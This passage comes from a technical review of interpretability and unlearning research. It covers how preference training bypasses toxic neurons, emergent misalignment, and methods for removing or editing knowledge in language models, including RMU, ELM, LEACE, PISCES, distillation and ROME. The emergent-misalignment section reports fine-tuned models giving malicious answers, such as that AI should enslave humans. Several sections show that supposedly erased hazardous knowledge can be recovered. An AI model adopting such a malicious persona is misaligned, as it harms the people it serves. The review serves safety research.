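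The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the others moved them towards it. The larger group included neurons whose value vectors point against toxicity and which had become more active. Changing all the neurons in this group and no others reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. Editing only the toxic neurons would have reproduced little of DPO's effect. Lee and colleagues seem to have been right that preference training leaves the toxic neurons in place, but wrong about how it bypasses them.

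### What a probe reads and what a model uses

Yang and colleagues trained probes that classified toxic text with more than 91% accuracy. Steering against the probe directions made all four models less toxic, so these directions can affect behaviour. Yet the neurons most closely aligned with them contributed little to the changes DPO made. A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies the concept. For instance, the probe directions in these toxicity studies correspond mainly to swear words, so they might miss a polite threat.

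Steering gives better evidence, but it can push activations to values that the model would never compute by itself. It therefore shows what a direction can do but doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by inserting values that the trained model produces, though they used averages over many prompts.

A probe can't show whether an edit to an association worked, because the concept stays readable either way. A probe that still works shows only that the edit did not remove the concept by accident. To test whether the association has changed, the developer has to activate the concept in many different ways and observe what the model does.

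### One persona behind many behaviours

A single feature can also be linked to many behaviours. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect that they first reported in February 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of test tasks, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. This happened in 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model, and the rate reached about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1.

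The insecure code alone does not explain the misalignment. When the researchers used the same code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for instance for teaching, similar misalignment did not appear. They hypothesize that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. Inoculation prompting, a training method, relies on a similar change of context. In another comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not become broadly malicious, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Harmful compliance and malice thus seem to be separate dispositions, though both make a model less safe.

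In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the link inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in this case 2.1 million. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and ranked the features by how much more active each became. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

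The strongest of these, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its increase in activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their sample. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. A villainous character makes bad medical advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens the character. Because the character is also linked to crime, cruelty and a desire for power, those become more likely too. This is a trait link of the kind described earlier.

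Reinforcement learning led to a similar result. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. It became misaligned, even though the reward was just a number and contained no examples of malice, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues take how easily the model became misaligned as a hint that training had drawn on something already present in it.

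Two newer studies support this idea. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

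Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful, and recorded the difference in activations. He used these differences to derive a subspace of four directions for each of four subjects. The subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding the shared persona to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

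### How cleanly do they come apart?

The toxic persona accounts for only part of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that steering towards it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering towards a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns matched the effect of any single feature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, and could partly predict the unevenness from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Editing one persona feature might therefore stop some of the behaviours and leave others.

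Refusal raises the same problem. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* worked with one refusal direction per model, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several mechanisms that influence refusal independently, so editing one may leave the rest working. But *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, concludes that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional". Both may be right if one main direction serves every language and smaller ones add to it in English. Even the main direction was weaker outside English, where the gap it produced between harmful and harmless requests fell from 2.8 to 0.75 in the Llama model that the study examined.

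Superposition can link concepts that have no connection in use. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders on colours and fixed red to one of four dimensions. When they deleted that dimension from the weights, the error for red rose by 0.33 and the error for cyan by 0.34, because cyan also depended on that dimension. A second design had five dimensions and a penalty that kept other colours out of red's dimension. Deletion then raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan unharmed. The reported networks were among the best of 60 training runs for each design. Ordinary chatbots are trained without such a penalty.

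Some evidence suggests that a model with emergent misalignment can lose the broad malice and keep the narrow habit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code on about 140 examples of correct health advice. Misalignment fell to 0.5%, yet the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one that they had retrained on secure code. Betley and colleagues also seem to have separated the two by adding a teaching context to their examples. But an educational purpose did not reduce misalignment in Nadaf's model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with that purpose. Insecure code had a weak effect on his model either way, so this result may have more to do with the model than with the hypothesis.

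Nadaf also tried to block the link directly by erasing the persona subspace from the activations at every step of fine-tuning on harmful data, so that training could not use it. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while erasing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. However, the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. In that model, at least, the narrow behaviour seems to have depended on the same persona as the broad misalignment.

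## How is a capability removed from a trained network, and how can one tell it is gone?

In the worked example, an engineer removed manipulation by fixing a single number at 0. Nobody can find such a number for a skill like virology in a language model, so most removal methods rely on further training. The developer collects a forget set, such as research papers on modifying viruses, and a retain set of ordinary text. The developer then trains the model to do worse on the forget set while trying to keep its performance on the retain set steady.

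### Training the model to get worse

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. The usual loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and each training step changes the weights to reduce this loss. Gradient ascent changes them to increase it. Because this can easily ruin the whole model, developers usually add a second term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss as

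loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where a larger α gives ordinary text more protection.

The forget term raises the model's loss on forget-set text, and that loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of the correct word from 0.5 to 0.01 raises its loss from 0.7 to 4.6, and lowering it to one in a million raises the loss to 13.8. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of answers that the model has already stopped giving. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as unstable and broadly damaging. A variant called maximum entropy avoids the problem by training the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text, which is a target it can reach.

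Both methods act on the model's output, and a very small change to the weights may be enough to produce the required output. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two-layer networks simple enough for a person to read the weights. Each network learned to recognise when a list of true-or-false inputs satisfied a formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". The researchers treated each bracketed clause as a concept. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from recognising one clause but hardly changed the weights for that clause. Their average cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

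### Scrambling the activations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations inside the model. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) the activations of the original model for the same text. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and a scale c. RMU then minimises

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

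The first term moves the activations for all dangerous text towards the same meaningless point. The second penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text.

The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the hazardous-knowledge test, used the same two-part loss with a more meaningful target. Its method, CUT, subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", and pushed the activations for dangerous text in the direction of the difference. CUT computed the loss at one layer and changed the weights of only three, so it needed little enough computation to use on a model with 34 billion parameters. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, because text on neighbouring subjects risked teaching the model the hazardous material again.

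In Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

### Using the model's own judgement

A model with scrambled activations tends to produce gibberish when someone raises the forgotten subject. Gandikota and colleagues trace this to the lack of any target for what the model should write instead. Their method, erasure of language memory (ELM), takes a target from the model itself. It compares the model's predictions after a prefix that introduces the writer as an expert on, say, bioweapons with those after a prefix that introduces a novice. The new probability of each token is proportional to

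p(token) × [p(token | novice) / p(token | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose only two words can come next, a technical term and a vague one. The model gives the technical term a probability of 0.6 without a prefix, 0.8 after the expert prefix and 0.2 after the novice prefix. With η = 1, its weight becomes 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15, and the weight of the vague word becomes 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After rescaling, the technical term has a probability of about 0.09.

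ELM fine-tunes the model to match these new probabilities on the forget set and its old probabilities on the retain set. For smaller models, it adds a term for fluency. The training changes only small add-on matrices in the early layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 71.3% to 32.2% with ELM and to 46.2% with RMU. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.6% with ELM and to 56.5% with RMU. RMU did much better on Zephyr-7B. The two methods scored about the same on both tests there, but ELM's text on the forgotten subjects was more fluent. Part of the gap on Llama may therefore reflect how well the researchers tuned RMU for a new model.

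### Projecting a concept out

Nobody can prove in advance where training will end. Linear concept erasure replaces training with a formula that has a proven guarantee. The best-known version is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023). It needs a sample of activations with labels, such as 1 for manipulative text and 0 for other text. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it changes an activation vector x to

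x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Working from right to left in the formula, LEACE subtracts the average from x and rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. (The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which is needed when the activations do not vary in some directions.) The matrix P then picks out the part that varies with the label. Finally, LEACE undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original x. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the ordinary projection used in steering if the activations already have an average of zero and vary equally in all directions.

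The edited activations have zero covariance with the label. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that achieves this. The result is called linear guardedness, which means that under a convex loss, the kind researchers normally use to train probes, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activations. A variant, Oracle LEACE, makes a more precise edit when the true label of every input is known. For a yes-or-no concept, it shifts each of the two groups of activations so that their averages coincide.

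A concept can remain in the activations even when the averages are equal. Suppose one number in the activations is always 0 for ordinary text, while for manipulative text it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet checking whether the number differs from 0 identifies every manipulative text. Even a simple threshold at −½ catches three quarters of them with no false alarms, although a linear probe trained in the usual way would learn nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that, in general, non-linear predictors may still recover the concept and a linear score may still rank inputs by it. LEACE also leaves in place the weights that computed the concept in earlier layers. It therefore meets the definition of removal only if everything that later reads the activations is a linear probe, which is not true of the later layers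 of a language model.

### Editing the weights that hold a concept

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning. PISCES works on the value vectors that neurons add to the activations when they fire. A single value vector may mix several concepts, so PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into features.

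To erase Harry Potter, PISCES lists the words that each feature most strongly promotes or suppresses and selects the features whose lists consist mainly of words from the books. A person then checks the selection. PISCES finds the value vectors in which a selected feature is strong, replaces the feature's positive amount with a negative one, rebuilds the vectors and writes them back into the model. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error, and thousands of these errors would harm the model's general ability.

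Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that such methods fail partly because they leave out the token embeddings at the model's input. The embedding for "Hogwarts" may carry knowledge about Harry Potter before any layer processes it. The paper adds EMBER to these methods, which approximates each embedding as a sum of shared directions, each used by only 1% of the tokens in the sample. EMBER selects the directions that appear mainly in tokens from text about the concept, has another language model check them, and subtracts their contribution from those tokens' embeddings. The edit changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

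EMBER's choice of direction matters as well as its choice of tokens. Used alone on Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise of the same size to the same embeddings lowered accuracy only to 76.9%. After the researchers used EMBER and an edit to the neurons to erase Harry Potter from a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the model could still describe Prince Harry but failed to recognise the wizard.

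### What a failed probe leaves open

Probes are a natural first check for knowledge that a model still holds but no longer outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a linear probe trained on half of the questions to pick the right answer out of four from the activations of a model treated with CUT. On the other half, the probe did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The paper concludes that CUT did more than hide the information superficially. Gandikota and colleagues found similarly low probe scores for RMU and ELM.

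Deeb and Roger reject this inference because a probe tests only activations, while the knowledge may still be in the weights. They point out that probes fail on RMU models, yet other researchers have recovered the knowledge from those models with hand-written prompts. The RMU loss trains the activations for dangerous text to become uninformative, so a probe of those activations should fail whether or not the knowledge survives elsewhere.

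### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, information has been removed from a model when the mutual information between it and the model's weights is zero. For example, if a model has truly lost the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its weights after unlearning should differ only by chance from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned it. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a language model, so Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test to estimate it.

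The usual relearning test measures how much retraining an unlearned model needs before its knowledge returns. It lacks a clear baseline, because retraining on the forgotten facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. The facts must be independent, so that learning one, such as the year of a battle, doesn't help with another, such as the year of an unrelated treaty.

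The researchers used three sets of questions, on the years of twentieth-century events, from MMLU and from a filtered version of WMDP, and divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. After making Llama 3 8B unlearn all five parts, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing its accuracy on the fifth part by that of the original model after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for gradient ascent with a retain term, for RMU and for a method that trains the model on random wrong answers, using versions of each method that reduced accuracy on the retain questions by at most 5%.

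Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years even when the researchers applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%. To test the procedure on knowledge they knew was present, they taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other forgotten birthdays raised it to 83%.

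Knowledge acquired through fine-tuning was easier to remove. Another experiment with invented birthdays did not confine the knowledge to certain layers. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, although it stayed high for RMU. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that unlearning methods look better than they are when tested on invented facts, which researchers must first fine-tune into the model.

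A high recovery rate is strong evidence of suppression. A low rate is weaker evidence of removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and Deeb and Roger would then expect retraining on some facts to leave the others hidden. Their test also works only for independent facts. It cannot show whether a model has lost the ability to write code, because training on some programming problems helps the model solve others.

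Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied a version of the test to 11 concepts. They removed the answers to their questions from text about each concept, then retrained the model on that text. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Related topics | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
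| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES performed best after retraining, but more than half of the original accuracy still returned. Some of its success also depends on the questions being open-ended. Suslik and two colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it suppresses open-ended answers but does poorly at lowering multiple-choice scores. (Suslik and one of the colleagues, Geva, had worked on PISCES.) A model can evidently lose the ability to produce a fact and still recognise it in a list.

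Their own results show that a low score may not mean a capability is gone. RMU lowered the average multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B across 18 concepts to 22.8%, slightly below guessing, but retraining on a few paragraphs about each concept raised it to 70%. With EMBER added, accuracy was 22.2% before retraining and 47% after. EMBER combined with a different edit to the neurons gave 29.1% before and 35% after, the smallest increase among the methods compared. That is close to the result removal should produce on this test, though accuracy on related topics fell from 92.4% to 76.4%.

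### Restoring features from the original model

Jang, Lee and colleagues brought back forgotten classes in image classifiers without retraining. The classifiers had been trained on a very large collection of images, then on a small set with ten classes. They made each classifier forget one class, such as birds, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features specific to that class at three layers. Removing these features from the original classifier cut its accuracy on the class by more than 80 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than 1 point, so the features do seem specific to that class.

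They then ran the same image through the original and the unlearned classifier, and changed each selected feature in the unlearned one to

unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

One of the methods trains the classifier on random labels for the forgotten class. It reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, and the intervention restored it to 100% at all three layers. The researchers also took the classifier that had been trained only on the first, large collection and trained it on the small set without birds. Its accuracy on birds was also 0% before the intervention, and 96 to 99.6% after it. They conclude that the features for birds came from the earlier training, which agrees with Deeb and Roger's finding that pretrained knowledge is harder to remove.

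The test makes restoration easier than it first appears. If a feature has a value of 1 in the original classifier and 0.2 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2, far above its original value. Some of the information about the bird also comes from the original classifier, so a high score shows that the later layers still turn a bird feature into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned classifier can detect a bird unaided. Only one of the 12 methods, which resets whole layers, scored 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion. But if the reset layers come after the altered features, the network may still represent birds and have lost only the link to the answer.

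### Moving the behaviour into new weights

If the old weights keep traces of the knowledge, a developer can try to transfer the model's good behaviour to weights that never held that knowledge. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher network's output probabilities. AI companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

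An experiment in *distillation robustifies unlearning* shows why the starting weights matter. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean. Korean was the capability to remove. They also trained an ideal comparison model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Anyone testing only their outputs would have concluded that Korean was gone. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed.

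A developer has no oracle, since building one would mean filtering the pretraining data and training again from scratch. The researchers therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean with gradient ascent, maximum entropy or RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized network. All the students relearned Korean more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were similar when they suppressed multiplication and division in models that could also add and subtract. Suppressing a skill in the teacher is enough because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which hardly reveal that skill.

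Distillation gives a worse student when the teacher was poorly unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher unlearned with maximum entropy. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to relearning than the maximum entropy teacher's student.

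Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the teacher. The starting weights are

(1 − α) × (teacher's weights) + α × β × (random noise)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α destroys more of the hidden capability but makes the repair longer, so the developer can choose how much compute to use for more resistance. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. The researchers report improved resistance on WMDP too. Even so, 60% of the compute needed to train a frontier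 model is a huge amount to use for removing one capability, unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway.

Kodama and colleagues used two-layer networks to compare gradient ascent with distillation into a student that saw only examples of the clauses to keep. In the distilled networks, the weights that had encoded the erased clause were on average at right angles to their old direction. Further training on all the clauses, including the erased one, restored it after a median of 9 passes through the data in the networks treated with gradient ascent, but did not restore it within 60 passes in the distilled networks. Training on the erased clause alone restored it in both, after 7 passes with gradient ascent and 17 with distillation.

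More surprisingly, the erased clause returned in 46% of the networks treated with gradient ascent when the researchers trained them only on *other* clauses. In a similar experiment with another shallow method, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path that unlearning had taken. If large models behave the same way, a developer could accidentally restore a dangerous capability during routine fine-tuning.

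### What removal costs

General exams miss much of the damage that removal does. In the table above, ELM left Gemma with 89.3% of its original score on MMLU but only 53.9% on topics related to the erased concept. For Harry Potter, those topics included *The Lord of the Rings* and the Marvel stories. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM harms neighbouring concepts. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes questions on chemical weapons but does not attempt to unlearn chemistry, because it was unclear whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

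Entanglement causes the damage, as it did to green and blue when the engineer erased red. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes the same problem in image-generator methods that compute the best overall compromise between erasing one concept and preserving a list of others. The best overall compromise may still fall short on individual concepts, especially when a preserved concept overlaps with the erased one.

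Erasing a concept can also damage a model's handling of individual words. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama with EMBER and an edit to the neurons, the model still described the scent of a rose correctly, but it wrote about a musical style when asked to define romance and repeated itself endlessly when asked for a romantic film. Incoherent answers were most common for words used mainly in connection with the erased concept. Methods that did not edit the embeddings showed the same pattern.

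Even perfect deletion would have other limits. A model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless parts, as Barez and colleagues warn, and the relearning test cannot measure this because it covers recall of separate facts. Users can also paste the deleted knowledge back into the prompt. Removal therefore protects best against people who lack the knowledge and cannot find it elsewhere.

Defenders of removal can reply that much of the damage to neighbouring knowledge comes from imprecise methods. Fine-tuning may change weights unrelated to the target, while a selective edit changes only those that encode it. The evidence partly supports them. PISCES preserved more knowledge of related topics than RMU or ELM in both models, though its lead over RMU in Llama was under one percentage point. Adding EMBER to three other methods raised multiple-choice accuracy on related topics by 8 to 11 percentage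 points in Gemma and by 1 to 4 in Llama. Suslik and colleagues had expected a similar effect, because a method that does not target the embeddings may have to change the rest of the network more to get the same result.

However, selective edits depend on finding the right features, and PISCES still reduced the models' accuracy on related topics by 12 to 16%. It worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, which had their own clear features in the sparse autoencoder, and worse for uranium, which had none.

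## How are the associations of a concept edited?

An engineer can change a single fact in a language model by calculating new weights for one layer. Links from a concept to a behaviour, or from one trait to another, depend on too many weights to be changed this way, so developers usually change them through training.

### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known fact editor, ROME (rank-one model editing). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the activations. They ran each prompt again with random noise on the subject's tokens, which often made the model lose the answer "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation vector to its original value.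 If the answer comes back, that vector carries information the model needs.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what a layer's neurons had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

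Meng and colleagues therefore treated the neurons in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The neurons' firing strengths form a list k, the key, which the layer multiplies by a matrix W. (The columns of W are the value vectors of the single neurons.) The result, Wk, is the value. At the last token of "Space Needle", k identifies the subject and Wk contains what the layer has stored about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the engineer needs a new value v and a new matrix W′ that returns v for this key but changes the output for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

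W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by k shows that the edit does what it should:

W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) = Wk + v − Wk = v

Any other key q receives a fraction of the same change, equal to (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). Suppose each key has two numbers, k is (1, 1), and the first number is typically twice as large as the second in ordinary text. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k is (¼, 1). The key (1, 0) receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change, and the key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, each would receive half. C shifts the side effects towards keys that are less common in ordinary text, but it cannot eliminate them while keys overlap.

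The engineer obtains k by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random openings. The engineer then searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The penalty is meant to preserve the concept, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases for the edited sentence and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited sentence but reduced the score on similar subjects to 40.4%. Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the weight changes kept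 that score at 70.3% but succeeded on only 48.7% of paraphrases.

In one example, researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The vaccine claim shows that the edit affected more than the training sentence, and that an edited model can add false details that were not part of the edit. Such edits also work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's landmark, because the model stores the reverse statement separately.

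ROME may not change a fact where the model stores it. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum post, cites a study by Hase and colleagues in which an edit's success did not seem to depend on whether the edited layer stored the fact. If so, ROME's results show only that a layer can control an answer, and the original association may survive elsewhere in the network.

### Replacing an answer with a refusal

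An editor that can replace "Seattle" with "Paris" can also replace it with "I don't know". Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, describe editing and unlearning as the same optimisation problem. Both minimise

(distance from the target on prompts that should change) + λ₁ × (drift on other prompts) + λ₂ × (size of the weight change)

and they differ only in the target. An editor uses a new fact, while an unlearning method uses a neutral reply.

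Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used several editors in this way in *Editing as Unlearning*. Besides ROME, they tried AlphaEdit, a successor that restricts the weight change to directions that other stored knowledge does not use, and WISE, which writes edits into a separate memory. They chose 40 questions about real-world facts for the models to forget. The table shows the similarity between a model's replies and the correct answers, where 1 is a full match. Before unlearning, the score was 0.82 for Llama 2 and 0.86 for Mistral, both with about 7 billion parameters.

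| Method | Llama 2: forget | Llama 2: retain | Mistral: forget | Mistral: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

In Llama 2, AlphaEdit gave the best balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge. WISE destroyed most of Mistral's other knowledge, although Li and colleagues write that AlphaEdit and WISE perform well in every setting. AlphaEdit also did badly on invented contracts that the researchers had first taught Llama 2 by fine-tuning. It lowered the score on the contracts to be forgotten from 1 to 0.05, but the score on the others fell to 0.25. With DPO, the two scores were 0.18 and 0.86. Deeb and Roger found the opposite pattern for removal, where fine-tuned knowledge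 was easier to erase.

ROME broke both models because it makes one edit at a time, and the changes accumulate. Meng and colleagues built it to study how models store facts, not to make large numbers of edits. Since many questions can share the same refusal, Li and colleagues joined questions in groups of five, which reduced 80 edits to 16. They scored each method as (1 − forget score) + retain score, for a maximum of 2. ROME scored 1.62, close to AlphaEdit at 1.64 and gradient ascent with a retain term at 1.60, while DPO scored 1.12.

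The effect of an edit also depends on the replacement. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, edited a model to forget a tenth of the questions in a set about invented authors. They replaced each answer with the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or an evasive reply that acknowledged the topic. Because the authors were invented, Hossain and Kagal could compare the result with a reference model that had never seen the forgotten material. With "dummy" as the replacement, the model edited with ROME passed their statistical test for similarity to the reference model, which none of the four ordinary unlearning methods did. But the edited model scored only 0.15 for general usefulness, compared with 0.61 for the reference model. With the longer replacements, ROME damaged the model so badly that it failed to answer many questions.

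The other method that passed the test, IKE, reached a usefulness score of 0.47 with wrong answers as the target. It adds examples of the new answers to the prompt without changing the weights, so the old association remains intact. WISE also preserves the original memory and sends selected questions elsewhere. Hossain and Kagal cite earlier work showing that, after editors rewrote the original weights, supposedly deleted answers could still be recovered from the activations and through rephrased questions. Changing an answer to a refusal therefore edits an association at most, and sometimes only suppresses it.

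Edits also spread unevenly to related facts. Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method called ReLearn in 13 models, using questions that ranged from broad subjects to specific details. AlphaEdit tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, especially after edits to broad subjects, while ReLearn often left related facts unchanged when they should have changed. Both methods taught the model a replacement fact in this study, so the comparison is between two ways of rewriting knowledge, not between rewriting and removal.

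### Redirecting a name to another concept

Rewriting answers one at a time is slow when a developer wants a model to forget everything about a subject. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu instead edit the earlier link from a name to the concept it activates. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), can make "Stephen King" activate the model's representation of Donald Trump, so that later layers retrieve facts about Trump.

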